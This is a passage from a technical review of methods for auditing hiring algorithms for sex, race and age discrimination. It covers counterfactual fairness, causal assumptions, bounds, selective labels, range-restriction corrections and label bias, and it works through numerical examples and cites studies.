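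| Cases of discrimination found | Actual record, groups of 25 | Adjusted record, groups of 25 | Actual record, groups of 500 | Adjusted record, groups of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 40 (1.1%) | 296 (8.4%) | 108 (3.1%) | 605 (17.3%) |
| Sex | 117 (1.2%) | 106 (1.1%) | 492 (5.2%) | 605 (6.3%) |

For race, the adjusted record produced five to eight times as many cases as the actual record. The imaginary school never sees race, so a white applicant with identical grades and score would always get the same decision. The cases found with the actual record must therefore come from white applicants whose records were similar but not identical. Most of the additional cases come from the causal model's changes to the records, so they are only as credible as that model.

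### Counterfactual fairness and its three steps

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed the best-known definition of fairness that uses the adjusted record. A model is counterfactually fair to a person if its output would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. For a woman with record *x*, this means

Pr(*Y*(man) = 1 | woman, *x*) = Pr(*Y*(woman) = 1 | woman, *x*).

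*Y*(man) is the model's decision on her recalculated record, *f*(man, *x*(man)), and *Y*(woman) is its decision on her actual record. The definition uses probabilities because the auditor may be unsure what the recalculated record would contain.

The equations of a causal model include background variables, which stand for everything about a person that the record leaves out and that sex does not affect. Suppose that

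experience = *u* − *c* × woman,

where "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men, *u* is the experience a person would have as a man, and *c* is the number of years that being a woman costs. An auditor calculates the counterfactual record of a woman with eight years of experience in three steps:

1. Infer her background variables from her actual record. Since 8 = *u* − *c*, her *u* is 8 + *c*.
2. Change her sex by setting "woman" to 0.
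3. Recompute everything that depends on sex. Her experience becomes 8 + *c*.

The third step also recalculates the variables that depend on experience. Suppose her record includes a skills test score, which equals 50 + 2 × experience + *v*, and she scored 70. Then her *v* is 4. If *c* is 2, as a man she would have had ten years of experience and scored 50 + 20 + 4, or 74.

Suppose a model never sees sex and selects everyone with at least nine years of experience. Male applicants average eight years and female applicants six. In both groups, experience is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of three years, so the model selects 37% of the men and 16% of the women. The table shows what the auditor would find under three assumptions about *c*.

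| Assumed cost of being a woman | Her experience as a man | Decision on her as a man | Share of all women selected as men | Average effect of sex | Rest of the 21-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 8 years | Reject | 16% | 0 points | 21 points |
| 0.5 years | 8.5 years | Reject | 20% | 4 points | 17 points |
| 2 years | 10 years | Select | 37% | 21 points | 0 points |

The selection model and the real records are the same in every row, so whether this woman lost an interview because of her sex depends entirely on whether *c*, which the auditor chose, is at least one year.

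Kusner and colleagues applied the procedure to a survey of the same 21,790 law students. They assumed that race, sex and an unobserved trait called "knowledge" each affect a student's college grades, admission test score and first-year law school grade. Models that predicted first-year grades from test scores and college grades were counterfactually unfair by race, even when they did not use race as an input, but looked fair by sex. Predictors that used only the inferred background variables were fair by construction but less accurate, with a typical error of 0.92 to 0.93 instead of 0.87.

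Those findings about race and sex also depend on the assumed equations. For this test, Kusner and colleagues assumed their fitted causal model was correct, and nothing in it influences both a student's race and grades. The model therefore attributes any average difference between racial groups to race. It shows almost no effect of sex because the men and women in the survey had similar scores.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity. They show that a counterfactually fair algorithm also selects both groups at the same rate, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with equal rates counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the equivalence. The model in the first row of the table above is counterfactually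 fair, but its selection rates differ by 21 points because the men and women who applied differ in ways that their sex did not cause. The two requirements can coincide only if there are no such differences.

### Why real records do not settle the assumption

The women who apply have two years less experience on average, but *c* is two years only if nothing else explains the gap. Suppose women entered the occupation in large numbers only recently, so the women who apply are younger than the men. If age accounts for 1.5 of the two years, *c* is 0.5, and if it accounts for both years, *c* is 0. An auditor whose file includes age can compare men and women of the same age. If the file omits age, then age is an unmeasured common cause, which affects both how likely an applicant is to be a woman and how much experience the applicant has. A file with only sex and experience fits all three rows of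 the table equally well, no matter how many people it contains.

Auditors also have to decide which variables influence which. They can draw these influences as a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Algorithms for finding such a graph test which variables remain related when others are held constant, but several graphs often pass the same tests. Suppose that women have shorter service and lower job grades than men. Long service may lead to promotion, or promotion may persuade people to stay. If sex also affects both directly, the two graphs fit any dataset equally well, but they predict different records for a woman if sex had not shortened her service. Two more years of service would also raise her grade if service leads to promotion, but not if promotion leads to longer service.

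Even a perfect experiment would not show how sex affected each applicant. Suppose researchers could assign sex at random at birth, and found that a model would select 40 of 100 applicants as women and 50 of them as men. The average effect is ten percentage points. Ten women might have lost an interview because of their sex while nobody gained one, or 50 might have lost one while 40 others gained one, or the numbers might fall anywhere in between. Kusner and colleagues similarly note that fairness rules that constrain only the average effect could permit strong discrimination against half of the population and in favour of the other half. They acknowledge that the equations behind individual counterfactuals generally cannot be falsified, even with experiments on every variable, and recommend treating them as provisional conjectures.

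An average effect is enough to show that a model puts women at a disadvantage, but an applicant who wants to show that she would have got the interview as a man needs the effect for her own record.

### Ranges and breaking points

An auditor can calculate the range of effects that the data allow instead of choosing one causal model. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, prove when a range is necessary. If the causal graph is known and there are no unmeasured common causes, the data determine the average effect on a group of applicants, unless the auditor defines the group by something that sex influences and that in turn influences the model's output.

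In the nine-year example, these assumptions would fix the average effect on all women at 21 points, but not the effect on women with eight years of experience, because experience is such a variable. For such variables, Wu and colleagues bound the effect using the highest and lowest selection rates that the model gives to men at any value. The model selects every man with nine years or more and no man with less, so the effect on women with eight years could be anywhere from 0 to 100 points, a range too wide to be of use to the auditor.

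The ranges are more informative when experience is one influence among several. Wu and colleagues generated 100,000 records with five yes-or-no variables from known equations, so they could compare each range with the true effect. *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (Su, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test with 20 variables and 2,000 records, without assuming that the direction of every arrow was known. The table gives the results for four types of person in each study. The effect is how much the chance of a favourable decision changes when the person's group is changed.

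| | True effect, points | Possible range, points |
|---|---|---|
| Graph known (Wu and colleagues) | 32.8 | 10.5 to 39.9 |
| | 46.7 | 17.7 to 47.1 |
| | −3.8 | −8.2 to 14.7 |
| | 14.5 | 14.5 to 37.4 |
| Graph partly known (Su and colleagues) | 18.6 | 17.3 to 44.6 |
| | −5.5 | −9.8 to 18.8 |
| | 21.1 | −2.3 to 23.2 |
| | 14.6 | −10.2 to 19.7 |

Every range contains the true effect, but each is 23 to 30 points wide. An auditor could have established the direction of the effect for three of the four types with the graph known, but for only one with the graph partly known, although two of the other three effects were larger than ten points. The studies used different data, so not all of the difference is due to the graph. Su and colleagues also warn that reversing a single arrow by mistake can make a variable that sex affects look unaffected.

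Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, also allow for unmeasured common causes. Their method lists the graphs that fit both the data and expert knowledge, draws many possible values of the effect under each graph, and reports an interval that covers most of those values. It works only with categorical variables, so an auditor would have to group years of experience into bands.

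A sensitivity analysis starts from one causal model and measures how much its conclusions change as an assumption fails. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, did this with the law school data. They built a predictor that was counterfactually fair under the assumptions that race affects college grades and test scores, and that grades also affect test scores. They then supposed that something unmeasured, perhaps family support, affected both grades and test scores, so that the parts of the two that the model didn't explain were correlated. For each strength of correlation, they recalculated the students' counterfactual records and measured how much the supposedly fair predictions would change with race.

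The unfairness rose noticeably as soon as the correlation moved away from 0, then only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and faster again above that. Negative correlations increased it less than positive ones. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a small error in their model caused the jump near 0 and that unstable calculations caused the rise above 0.9. They found a similar pattern in the 2014 staff survey of the UK's National Health Service, where they predicted health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation.

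The predictor built to be fair scored better than ordinary ones, with or without race as an input, at every strength of correlation. This comparison offers limited reassurance because the scores measure different quantities. The fair predictor's score measures how much its own predictions would change with race, while an ordinary predictor's score measures how far its predictions are from those of the fair predictor.

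Kilbertus and colleagues also suggest working backwards from the level of unfairness the auditor considers unacceptable. The auditor finds the weakest unmeasured influence that would produce it and asks experts whether an influence that strong is plausible. This would work well in the nine-year example because the auditor would not have to choose a value for *c*. The audit report could state that the woman with eight years lost an interview because of her sex if being a woman reduced her experience by at least a year, and that the average effect exceeds five points if the reduction is more than about seven months. Readers who know the occupation can then judge whether reductions of that size are likely.

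### Which paths count as unfair

Suppose everyone agrees that the applicant would have ten years of experience instead of eight if she were a man. She lost half a year because employers turned her down for being a woman, and a year and a half because she looked after her children. If only the refusals count as unfair, the fair comparison is a man with 8.5 years, whom the model rejects. If the childcare also counts, it is a man with ten years, whom the model selects. More data cannot settle whether the childcare should count, because the two sides already agree on the facts.

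A path-specific effect is one that an auditor calculates along only some causal routes. The simplest split is between direct and indirect effects. For a woman with record *x*, the direct effect is *f*(man, *x*) − *f*(woman, *x*), the change from altering only the sex entry. The indirect effect is *f*(woman, *x*(man)) − *f*(woman, *x*), the change from giving her the record she would have had as a man while leaving the sex entry alone. A *ceteris paribus* comparison measures the direct effect, which is always zero for a model whose inputs include neither sex nor any sign of it. A *mutatis mutandis* comparison also includes the indirect effect.

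Rho and colleagues add a third quantity, the spurious effect, which is the part of the gap that comes from common causes such as age. In the COMPAS reoffending data, they found that being African-American was associated with higher risk scores through this effect. An auditor who treated the whole racial gap as an effect of race would have missed this.

The tool *D-BIAS* (Ghai and Mueller, 2022) displays a causal graph of a dataset and lets the user delete or weaken arrows that seem unfair. It then generates new records with those influences removed or reduced. Ghai and Mueller tested it on a simulated dataset of 4,000 job candidates in which 26% of the men and 15% of the women got the job. Sex affected the decision directly and through the candidate's degree subject, since fewer women had studied computer science.

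| Arrows deleted | Gap between men and women who got the job |
|---|---|
| None | 11 points |
| Sex to job | 6 points |
| Sex to job, and sex to degree subject | 1 point |

Someone who thinks an employer may fairly prefer computer scientists would attribute about five points of the gap to unfair treatment, while someone who objects to the influences that keep women out of computer science would attribute about ten. These figures describe past hiring decisions in the data, not a selection model's output, but an auditor could split a model's selection gap the same way.

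The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) faced the same choice with its simulated recruiting data. The dataset records each applicant's sex, race, years of experience, qualifications, employment gaps and several other features, and whether the employer hired them. CDEI treated experience as a legitimate factor, so a model could select men and women at different rates if the difference came from their experience. But it warned that experience might itself reflect the hiring bias the exercise was meant to remove.

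The law gives some guidance on causal paths. Alvarez and Ruggieri explain that under EU law an employer cannot in principle justify direct discrimination, but can justify indirect discrimination if the practice has a legitimate aim and is proportionate. A court may therefore accept an experience requirement even when the whole effect of sex runs through experience. Courts decide this case by case, so auditors have no fixed legal list of which arrows to delete from a causal graph.

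Separating the paths also requires more causal knowledge than measuring the total effect. In the example of service and job grade, the total effect of sex on grade is the same in both graphs, but the part that runs through service differs. *PC-Fairness* (2019) gives a method for calculating the possible range of a path-specific effect when the data do not determine it. An auditor who reports the effect through one path should therefore expect to report a range, even when the total effect is a single number.

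### Simulated hiring data with a known effect

Auditors write the equations that generate simulated records, so they can calculate every counterfactual exactly, which they can't do with real records. This makes simulated records valuable for testing an audit method before anyone relies on its results.

An auditor could simulate a pool for the nine-year example in which being a woman reduces experience by half a year and the women's lower age accounts for the other year and a half of the experience gap. The true average effect is four points. A method that attributes the whole gap to sex will report 21 points, and the auditor will know that the method fails when the ages of men and women differ. The test cannot show whether those ages differ among the employer's real applicants.

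Ghai and Mueller used their simulated candidates to test an algorithm that infers a causal graph from data. They deliberately left out one variable, scholastic aptitude, which affected both the candidates' school test scores and their college grades. The algorithm found many of the true arrows but could not determine the direction of some others, such as the one between age and work experience. It also linked test scores directly to college grades, although neither affected the other in the simulation. With real data, the researchers could have suspected this link was false but would have had no true graph to check it against.

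D-BIAS nearly eliminated the sex gap in these records, but the test favoured it. Ghai and Mueller generated each variable that depends on others as a linear function of its causes, and the tool fits mostly linear equations. D-BIAS also relies on the user to correct the graph, and the user in this demonstration had a good idea of how the candidates' careers worked. A real employer's records might follow nonlinear equations and contain influences the user has not thought of.

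Wu and colleagues showed how much the choice of equations can matter. They tested one of the methods that Kusner and colleagues proposed, which assumes that each variable equals some function of its causes plus an independent error. Their simulated yes-or-no data did not fit that assumption. They compared the method with an ordinary logistic regression. The method removed an effect of 100 points for one type of person, as intended, but left an effect of 100 points in place for another and created an effect of 23 points for a third, where the ordinary model had none. An auditor who used the same assumption to generate counterfactual records could make similar errors, and would have no true values to check the records against.

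Simulated data can also be more balanced than real data usually is. CDEI noted this about its own dataset, which had equal numbers of men and women and of white and non-white applicants. A method that works well on such a dataset may be much less reliable for a group that makes up 2% of an employer's applicants.

### The dispute over sex and race as causes

Some critics doubt that it makes sense to ask what a person's record would have been under another sex or race. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in a 2018 article that this counterfactual approach rests on a misunderstanding of what race is. As Alvarez and Ruggieri summarise the argument, race is a social category that has shaped people's opportunities and also affects what their other characteristics mean to those around them, so a researcher cannot switch it while the rest of the person stays the same. A Black applicant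 and a white applicant with identical records have probably not had equivalent lives, so comparing them does not isolate race. Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu later extended the argument to sex.

This is mainly an objection to the *ceteris paribus* comparator, and Alvarez and Ruggieri offer the *mutatis mutandis* comparator as a response. But Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) point out in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that an analyst who adjusts the record must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world. The white counterpart of a Black applicant might have grown up in the same neighbourhood, in a family with the same rank in the income distribution, or with different parents altogether. Each version has a different school, work history and record. Kusner and colleagues accept part of this. They argue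 that if race is a protected attribute and the mother's race influences it, the mother's race should count as protected too. Changing an applicant's race would then also involve changing facts about earlier generations.

Kusner and colleagues nevertheless think it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They regard "changing race" as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For example, researchers change the race that an employer perceives when they randomise the names on job applications.

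James Greiner and Donald Rubin had already proposed an approach that replaces a person's race with the decision-maker's perception of it, which can vary while the person stays the same. They treat everything that happened before the decision-maker first perceived the applicant's race as given. This approach makes the counterfactual much clearer and suits matched résumés, but it limits what an audit can find. If a model receives no signal of sex, there is no perceived sex to change, so the effect in the nine-year example is zero, regardless of why the women have less experience.

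Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson ask how much of a racial gap would remain if some other factor, such as income or education, had the same distribution in both groups, a question that doesn't require changing anyone's race. An auditor can ask the same question about sex and, with access to the model, answer it by giving more weight to the records of women with long experience, until women's experience has the same distribution as men's. In the nine-year example, the 21-point gap then disappears, whatever the value of *c*. The auditor learns that the gap in selection comes from the gap in experience, but not whether discrimination caused the gap in experience.

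US law makes it difficult to give up causal questions entirely. Xiang (2021), in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, notes that US statutes define discrimination as treating people differently "because of" a protected attribute. The Supreme Court has required "robust causality" between a policy and a disparity before holding a defendant liable for disparate impact. Alvarez and Ruggieri object that Kohler-Hausmann criticises the counterfactual approach without proposing another way to test for discrimination. This is a practical reason to keep using counterfactuals, but it does not answer the objection that some of them may be meaningless. An auditor can at least specify what changes in the counterfactual (the name, the perceived race, the years of experience or the whole upbringing), so that critics can judge whether that change makes sense.

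## Unobserved job performance and biased past decisions

A model may select women less often than men because it overlooks capable women, or because a smaller share of the women who apply are capable. To find out which, an auditor has to know who would have done the job well. The auditor can then calculate the true positive rate, the share of a group's capable applicants whom the model selects. If this rate is the same for every group, the model satisfies equality of opportunity.

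Employers record performance only for people they hire. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes the same gap in bail decisions, where a court never learns whether a detained defendant would have failed to return. A label is the outcome a model is trained to predict or tested against, and labels are selective when earlier decisions determine who has one.

Suppose a model selects 40 of 100 applicants from group A and 20 of 100 from group B, and the employer hires them all. Of these, 32 from group A and 16 from group B turn out to be good workers, which is 80% of the hires in each group. A synthetic file that includes performance must contain invented values for the other 60 applicants in group A and 80 in group B, who were not hired.

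| Rejected applicants who would have been good, A | Rejected applicants who would have been good, B | Share of A's good candidates selected | Share of B's good candidates selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 84% | 67% |
| 20% | 5% | 73% | 80% |

In the top row, group A has 6 good candidates among the rejected, so the model found 32 of its 38 good candidates. Group B has 8, so the model found 16 of 24. In the bottom row, the model found a larger share in group B than in group A, although the employer's records are the same. Without any assumption about the rejected applicants, the share could be from 35% to 100% for A and from 17% to 100% for B.

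### What a copied workforce leaves out

A copy of a personnel file has performance ratings for everyone in it, but biased hiring can create a difference between groups in the file that did not exist among the applicants. Suppose ability is spread evenly from 0 to 100 among both male and female applicants, and a manager hires men with ability above 50 and women with ability above 70. The men hired then average 75 and the women 85, and a perfect copy of the file reproduces this ten-point gap.

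An auditor who tests selection models on the copy can reach the wrong conclusion in either direction. A model that selects everyone with ability above 80 would select 20% of male and 20% of female applicants. In the copied workforce, it selects 40% of the men and 67% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.60 for men. A second model deducts ten points from every woman, so it selects 20% of male and 10% of female applicants. In the copied workforce, it selects 40% of the men and 33% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.83 for women, which passes the four-fifths rule.

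The same gap affects models trained on employee records. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that a manager's bias against a group can make a model favour that group, an effect they call bias reversal. They assume that the manager demands more of one group and can see signs of ability, perhaps from an interview, that are missing from the data. The people hired from that group are then better than their records suggest, so the model predicts better performance for everyone in the group.

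The result depends on what the model is trained to predict. In the table, a good worker is anyone with ability above 60, and the model's only input is each person's sex.

| What the model predicts | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Good work, learned from employees only | 80% | 100% |
| Being hired, learned from all applicants | 50% | 30% |
| Good work, with every rejected applicant counted as a failure | 40% | 30% |
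| True share of good workers among applicants | 40% | 40% |

Rambachan and Roth tested this on New York police records of more than 350,000 searches. They made synthetic training sets by deleting the results of some searches, as though officers had applied a lower threshold of suspicion to African Americans. As the simulated bias increased, models trained on the remaining search results placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half. Models trained to predict the search decision, or to treat people who were not searched as carrying nothing, placed more of them there.

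Bias reversal also depends on how the manager discriminates. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes a hypothetical male manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only if they interviewed badly. If he hired women with ability between 50 and 70, their average would be 60, and a synthetic copy of the employee file would understate women's ability instead of overstating it. The file does not show which kind of manager made the hiring decisions.

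A model can also disadvantage the group that past decision-makers held to a higher standard, even after its developer has corrected it for fairness. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, study models adjusted to have equal true positive rates among the people earlier decision-makers accepted. Suppose a developer can measure ability and wants to select half of the good workers of each sex. Good male employees range from 60 to 100, so the cutoff for men is 80. Good female employees range from 70 to 100, so the cutoff for women is 85. But good applicants of both sexes range from 60 to 100, so the model selects 50% of the good men who apply and only 38% of the good women.

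Kallus and Zhou found the same pattern in New York's stop-and-frisk data. They adjusted a model so that, according to the police records, it would target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They then estimated that, in the city's whole population, it would still target 11% of innocent white people, but 14% of innocent Black people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people.

These two results are compatible. In Rambachan and Roth's model, the algorithm lacks information that the manager had, so it overestimates the women. In the two-cutoff example, the developer sees that the women employees are better and sets a higher standard for them. An auditor who knows only that past hiring was biased therefore cannot predict which group a new model will favour.

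### Corrections for range restriction

Industrial psychologists have worked on the problem of missing outcomes since at least the 1940s. They usually judge a hiring test by the correlation between its scores and later job performance. If an employer hires only high scorers, its staff have a narrow range of scores, which tends to weaken the correlation. This is called range restriction.

The simplest correction applies when the employer hired on the test score itself. Let *r* be the correlation among employees and *u* the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores. The estimated correlation among applicants is

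*R* = *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²).

Suppose test scores are evenly distributed from 0 to 100, and the employer again hires men above 50 and women above 70. Men's scores are then spread half as widely among employees as among applicants (*u* = 2), and women's 30% as widely (*u* = 3.33). If the correlation is 0.30 among male employees and 0.19 among female employees, the test seems to work less well for women. The correction gives about 0.53 for both.

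The formula assumes that the relationship between scores and performance is a straight line and that performance varies equally around it at every score. Nobody can check either assumption below the cutoff, where there are no employees. *Validity of the GRE without Restriction of Range* reports a rare case with almost no restriction, in a psychology department that admitted doctoral students without regard to their scores on the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. The scores varied about as much among the 138 students who enrolled as among the 204 who applied, and they correlated with performance at between 0.55 and 0.70, considerably higher than usual. This supports the idea that restriction hides real relationships, but the evidence comes from only one department.

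Bakhos, Elíasdóttir and colleagues, in *Inverse Propensity Weighting for evaluating employee assessments*, a study from Amazon's hiring research group, tested the traditional corrections against an alternative. Inverse propensity weighting makes each employee stand for similar applicants who were not hired. If applicants with a certain kind of record had a one in ten chance of being hired, each employee with that record counts ten times. Formally, the weight is

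*w* = Pr(hired) / Pr(hired | record),

where the numerator is the overall hiring rate, and a separate model estimates the denominator from features such as the text of the résumé.

Because Bakhos and colleagues simulated the candidates, they knew every candidate's performance and could calculate each method's error. They tested three situations. In the "linear" situation, the straight-line assumption holds. In "overfit", scores predict performance only among well-qualified candidates, who are a minority of applicants but most of those hired. In "well-fit", the relationship between scores and performance is stronger among all candidates than among employees. The table gives each method's average error in estimating the correlation, with 100,000 simulated candidates.

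| Method | Linear | Overfit | Well-fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.020 | +0.122 | −0.151 |
| Traditional, selection on the score (Case II) | −0.016 | +0.143 | −0.081 |
| Traditional, selection on something unrecorded (Case V) | +0.003 | +0.146 | 0.000 |
| Plain inverse propensity weighting | −0.101 | −0.128 | −0.157 |
| Weighting with capped and rescaled weights | −0.004 | −0.008 | 0.000 |

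Plain weighting did no better than no correction. Bakhos and colleagues traced its errors to noise in the estimated chances of being hired, which can give a few people enormous weights. Capping the largest weights and rescaling the rest to average one nearly eliminated the error. The traditional Case V correction also did well in two of the three situations, but it needs to know how much performance varies among all applicants, which an employer cannot observe.

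The simulation favored weighting. The method received each candidate's true chance of being hired with some noise added, and in the linear situation that chance depended directly on the candidate's future performance. A real employer would have to estimate the chance of being hired from résumés. The study also did not compare men with women or one racial group with another.

### When weighting works in hiring

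Weighting assumes that rejected applicants would have performed as well as hired ones with the same record. In the example of groups A and B, suppose all applicants have similar records. Each hire in group A then stands for 2.5 applicants and each hire in group B for five. The weighted data would imply 80 good candidates in each group, and the model would appear to have found 40% of them in A and 20% in B. If whoever chose the hires could tell good candidates from bad ones using information that isn't in the records, 80 is far too many.

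Weighting also requires that every kind of applicant had some chance of being hired. If the employer never hired anyone without a degree, the data contain no employees who can represent those applicants. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard adjustments often fail under selective labels even when the data contain everything the decision-makers saw. They propose using cases where experts decide consistently to help fill in the missing outcomes. For hiring, this would be risky if the recruiters shared a prejudice, because their agreement would be mistaken for evidence about the people they rejected.

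*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) had unusually good conditions for weighting. It studied 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, without meeting them, so the data included nearly everything the recruiters saw. The data did leave out some details, such as the name of an applicant's university, for which they gave only a rank.

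Li and colleagues used weighting to compare the recruiters with two selection models. The conventional model chose the applicants it predicted were most likely to be hired if interviewed. The "exploration" model added a bonus for uncertainty, which favoured kinds of applicants the firm had rarely interviewed.

| | Share of those selected who would be hired | Black or Hispanic share of those selected |
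|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Conventional model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploration model | 27% | 24.3% |

Estimating the two models' hiring rates required an assumption, because the firm never interviewed most of the applicants the models selected. The racial shares could be calculated without one, because the firm knew the race of applicants who had stated it, including those it didn't interview.

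Li and colleagues checked the assumption at a firm that assigned applicants to recruiters at random, where some recruiters were stricter than others. If recruiters could spot talent that the data missed, the strict ones should have picked better candidates. They did not, which makes weighting more credible at this firm than at one where managers reject people after an interview.

*The Selective Labels Problem* also uses differences between decision-makers, in a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient manager hires 40 of 100 applicants and a strict manager hires 20 of a comparable 100. The auditor has the model reject 20 of the lenient manager's 40 hires, then compares the performance of the remaining 20 with that of the strict manager's hires. This comparison uses only real outcomes, but the auditor learns nothing about applicants whom even the lenient manager rejected, who may include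 many of the capable people in a group that all the managers disliked.

### Ranges and random hiring

An auditor who can't defend a single assumption about the rejected applicants can test several. In the example of groups A and B, let *a* and *b* be the shares of rejected applicants who would have been good. The model finds the same proportion of good candidates in both groups when

32 / (32 + 60*a*) = 16 / (16 + 80*b*),

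which simplifies to *b* = 0.375*a*. The model therefore finds a smaller share of B's good candidates unless the rejected applicants from B are less than three-eighths as likely to be good as those from A. As with causal models, an auditor can report this breaking point and leave readers to judge it. An auditor who prefers synthetic files can generate several, with different values of *a* and *b*, and report whether the conclusion holds in all of them.

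*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops this approach for realistic data. The analyst sets a limit on how far selected and rejected people with the same record can differ in their outcomes, and the method returns the possible range of measures such as the true positive rate. The paper applies the method to personal loans at an Australian bank. An analysis that ignored unrecorded differences between applicants suggested that a credit score was more accurate for people with higher incomes. The paper calculates how large those differences would have to be for the gap in accuracy to disappear, which it calls the "breakdown" level.

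An auditor can sometimes answer one legal question without any such limit, namely whether a less discriminatory alternative to the model exists. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) measures fairness by the difference in selection rates, which requires no performance data, and accuracy by the share of wrong decisions. In some cases, the observed data show that a model can be improved whatever the missing outcomes are. The method then constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. So far this is a mathematical result, and Liu and colleagues are still preparing software and applications to real data.

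The most direct remedy is to hire some rejected applicants at random and measure their performance. This requires no assumption about what recruiters noticed, as long as the applicants accept the job and stay long enough for the employer to judge their work. But it is expensive, and small samples give imprecise estimates. An employer that hired 20 such applicants and found two good workers could conclude only that the true share of good workers among rejected applicants was probably between 1% and 32%. Across most of that range, either group A or group B could have the higher share.

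An exploration model is a cheaper way to learn about neglected groups because the firm interviews people with a realistic chance of being hired. But the people it selects are not a random sample of rejected applicants, so an auditor would still have to adjust for how the model chose them. Li and colleagues tested their exploration model on past records and could update it only with applicants whom recruiters had interviewed.

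### When the labels themselves are biased

Li and colleagues measured quality mainly by whether the firm would hire an applicant after an interview, because they had performance ratings for only a small number of employees. If interviewers were prejudiced, some capable people would be labeled as poor candidates. This is label bias, where the recorded outcome differs systematically from the outcome it is meant to represent. Performance ratings can also be biased. If an employer hired at random but a prejudiced supervisor rated the staff, everyone hired would have a label, but many of the labels would be wrong.

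Records alone cannot reveal whether past decisions were biased. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes this point about diagnoses, which might differ between groups because of real differences in illness or because doctors are biased, and says researchers may need a carefully planned experiment to tell which. In hiring, a test with matched résumés can serve as that experiment because the groups it compares are equally qualified on paper.

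*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) uses such an experiment, on age rather than sex or race, to examine models trained on past decisions. In the experiment, published in 2019, Neumark, Burn and Button sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security in 11 US cities. The invented applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old. Employers called back the middle group 18% less often than the youngest, and the oldest group 35% less often.

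Sariola and colleagues combined the two older groups. In their data, 19% of younger applicants and 14% of older ones received a callback. They reasoned that the rates would have been equal without discrimination, so some labels had to change. To decide which, they trained a model to predict callbacks and had it score every résumé twice, once as a younger person's and once as an older person's. The difference estimates how much age mattered for that résumé. Their procedure repeatedly changes one younger applicant's callback to a rejection and one older applicant's rejection to a callback, until the rates are equal. It is supposed to start with the applicants for whom age mattered most. (As printed, the algorithm instead picks the older applicants for whom being younger would have helped least, which looks like a slip.)

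On the whole dataset, this would change about 408 labels in each group, together 2% of all labels. The correct number of changes depends on what employers would have done without discrimination. The procedure keeps the total number of callbacks fixed, which gives both groups a callback rate of about 15.7%. If fair employers would instead have called back older applicants at the younger group's rate of 19%, the wrong labels are nearly 1,200 rejections of older applicants and none of the callbacks to younger ones.

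A few changed labels can greatly alter a fairness measure. Sariola and colleagues compared false positive rates, where a false positive is an applicant whom the model selects but whose label is "no callback". In their illustration, 100 younger and 100 older applicants have that label, and the model selects 30 of the younger and 20 of the older, a gap of 10 percentage points. If bias caused 20 other younger applicants to get callbacks and 20 of the 100 older applicants to be rejected, and the model selected 15 from each group of 20, then correcting the labels gives 45 false positives among 120 younger applicants and 5 among 80 older ones. The gap grows to 31 points, although the model's decisions have not changed.

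They then trained models on the experiment's data and had each select the top 16% of applicants. A common way to make such a model fairer is to equalise callback rates in the training data, here by deleting older applicants who received no callback. The table gives results for a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. A positive gap means the model favoured younger applicants.

| Training data | Labels used for testing | Gap in false positive rates |
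|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | +3.8 points |
| Callback rates equalised by deletion | Original | −3.1 points |
| Callback rates equalised by deletion | Corrected | +4.2 points |
| Labels corrected | Corrected | +1.7 points |

Deletion seemed to have turned a preference for younger applicants into a slight preference for older ones when measured with the original labels, but the same model still favoured younger applicants when measured with the corrected labels. A neural network trained in the same way had a corrected gap of 9.5 points, which is the "roughly 10%" disparity that Sariola and colleagues say ordinary measures miss. Correcting the training labels as well reduced the random forest's gap by 60% and slightly lowered its accuracy.

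The contrast grew when the researchers made the data worse. They removed older applicants who had received callbacks until the difference in callback rates doubled to ten points. The random forest trained on equalised data then had a gap of −3.8 points by the original labels and +13.3 by the corrected ones. In another test, they correlated age with a useful skill, as might happen among real applicants, by resampling the data until 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish. The neural network's gap was −11 points by the original labels and +27 by the corrected ones.

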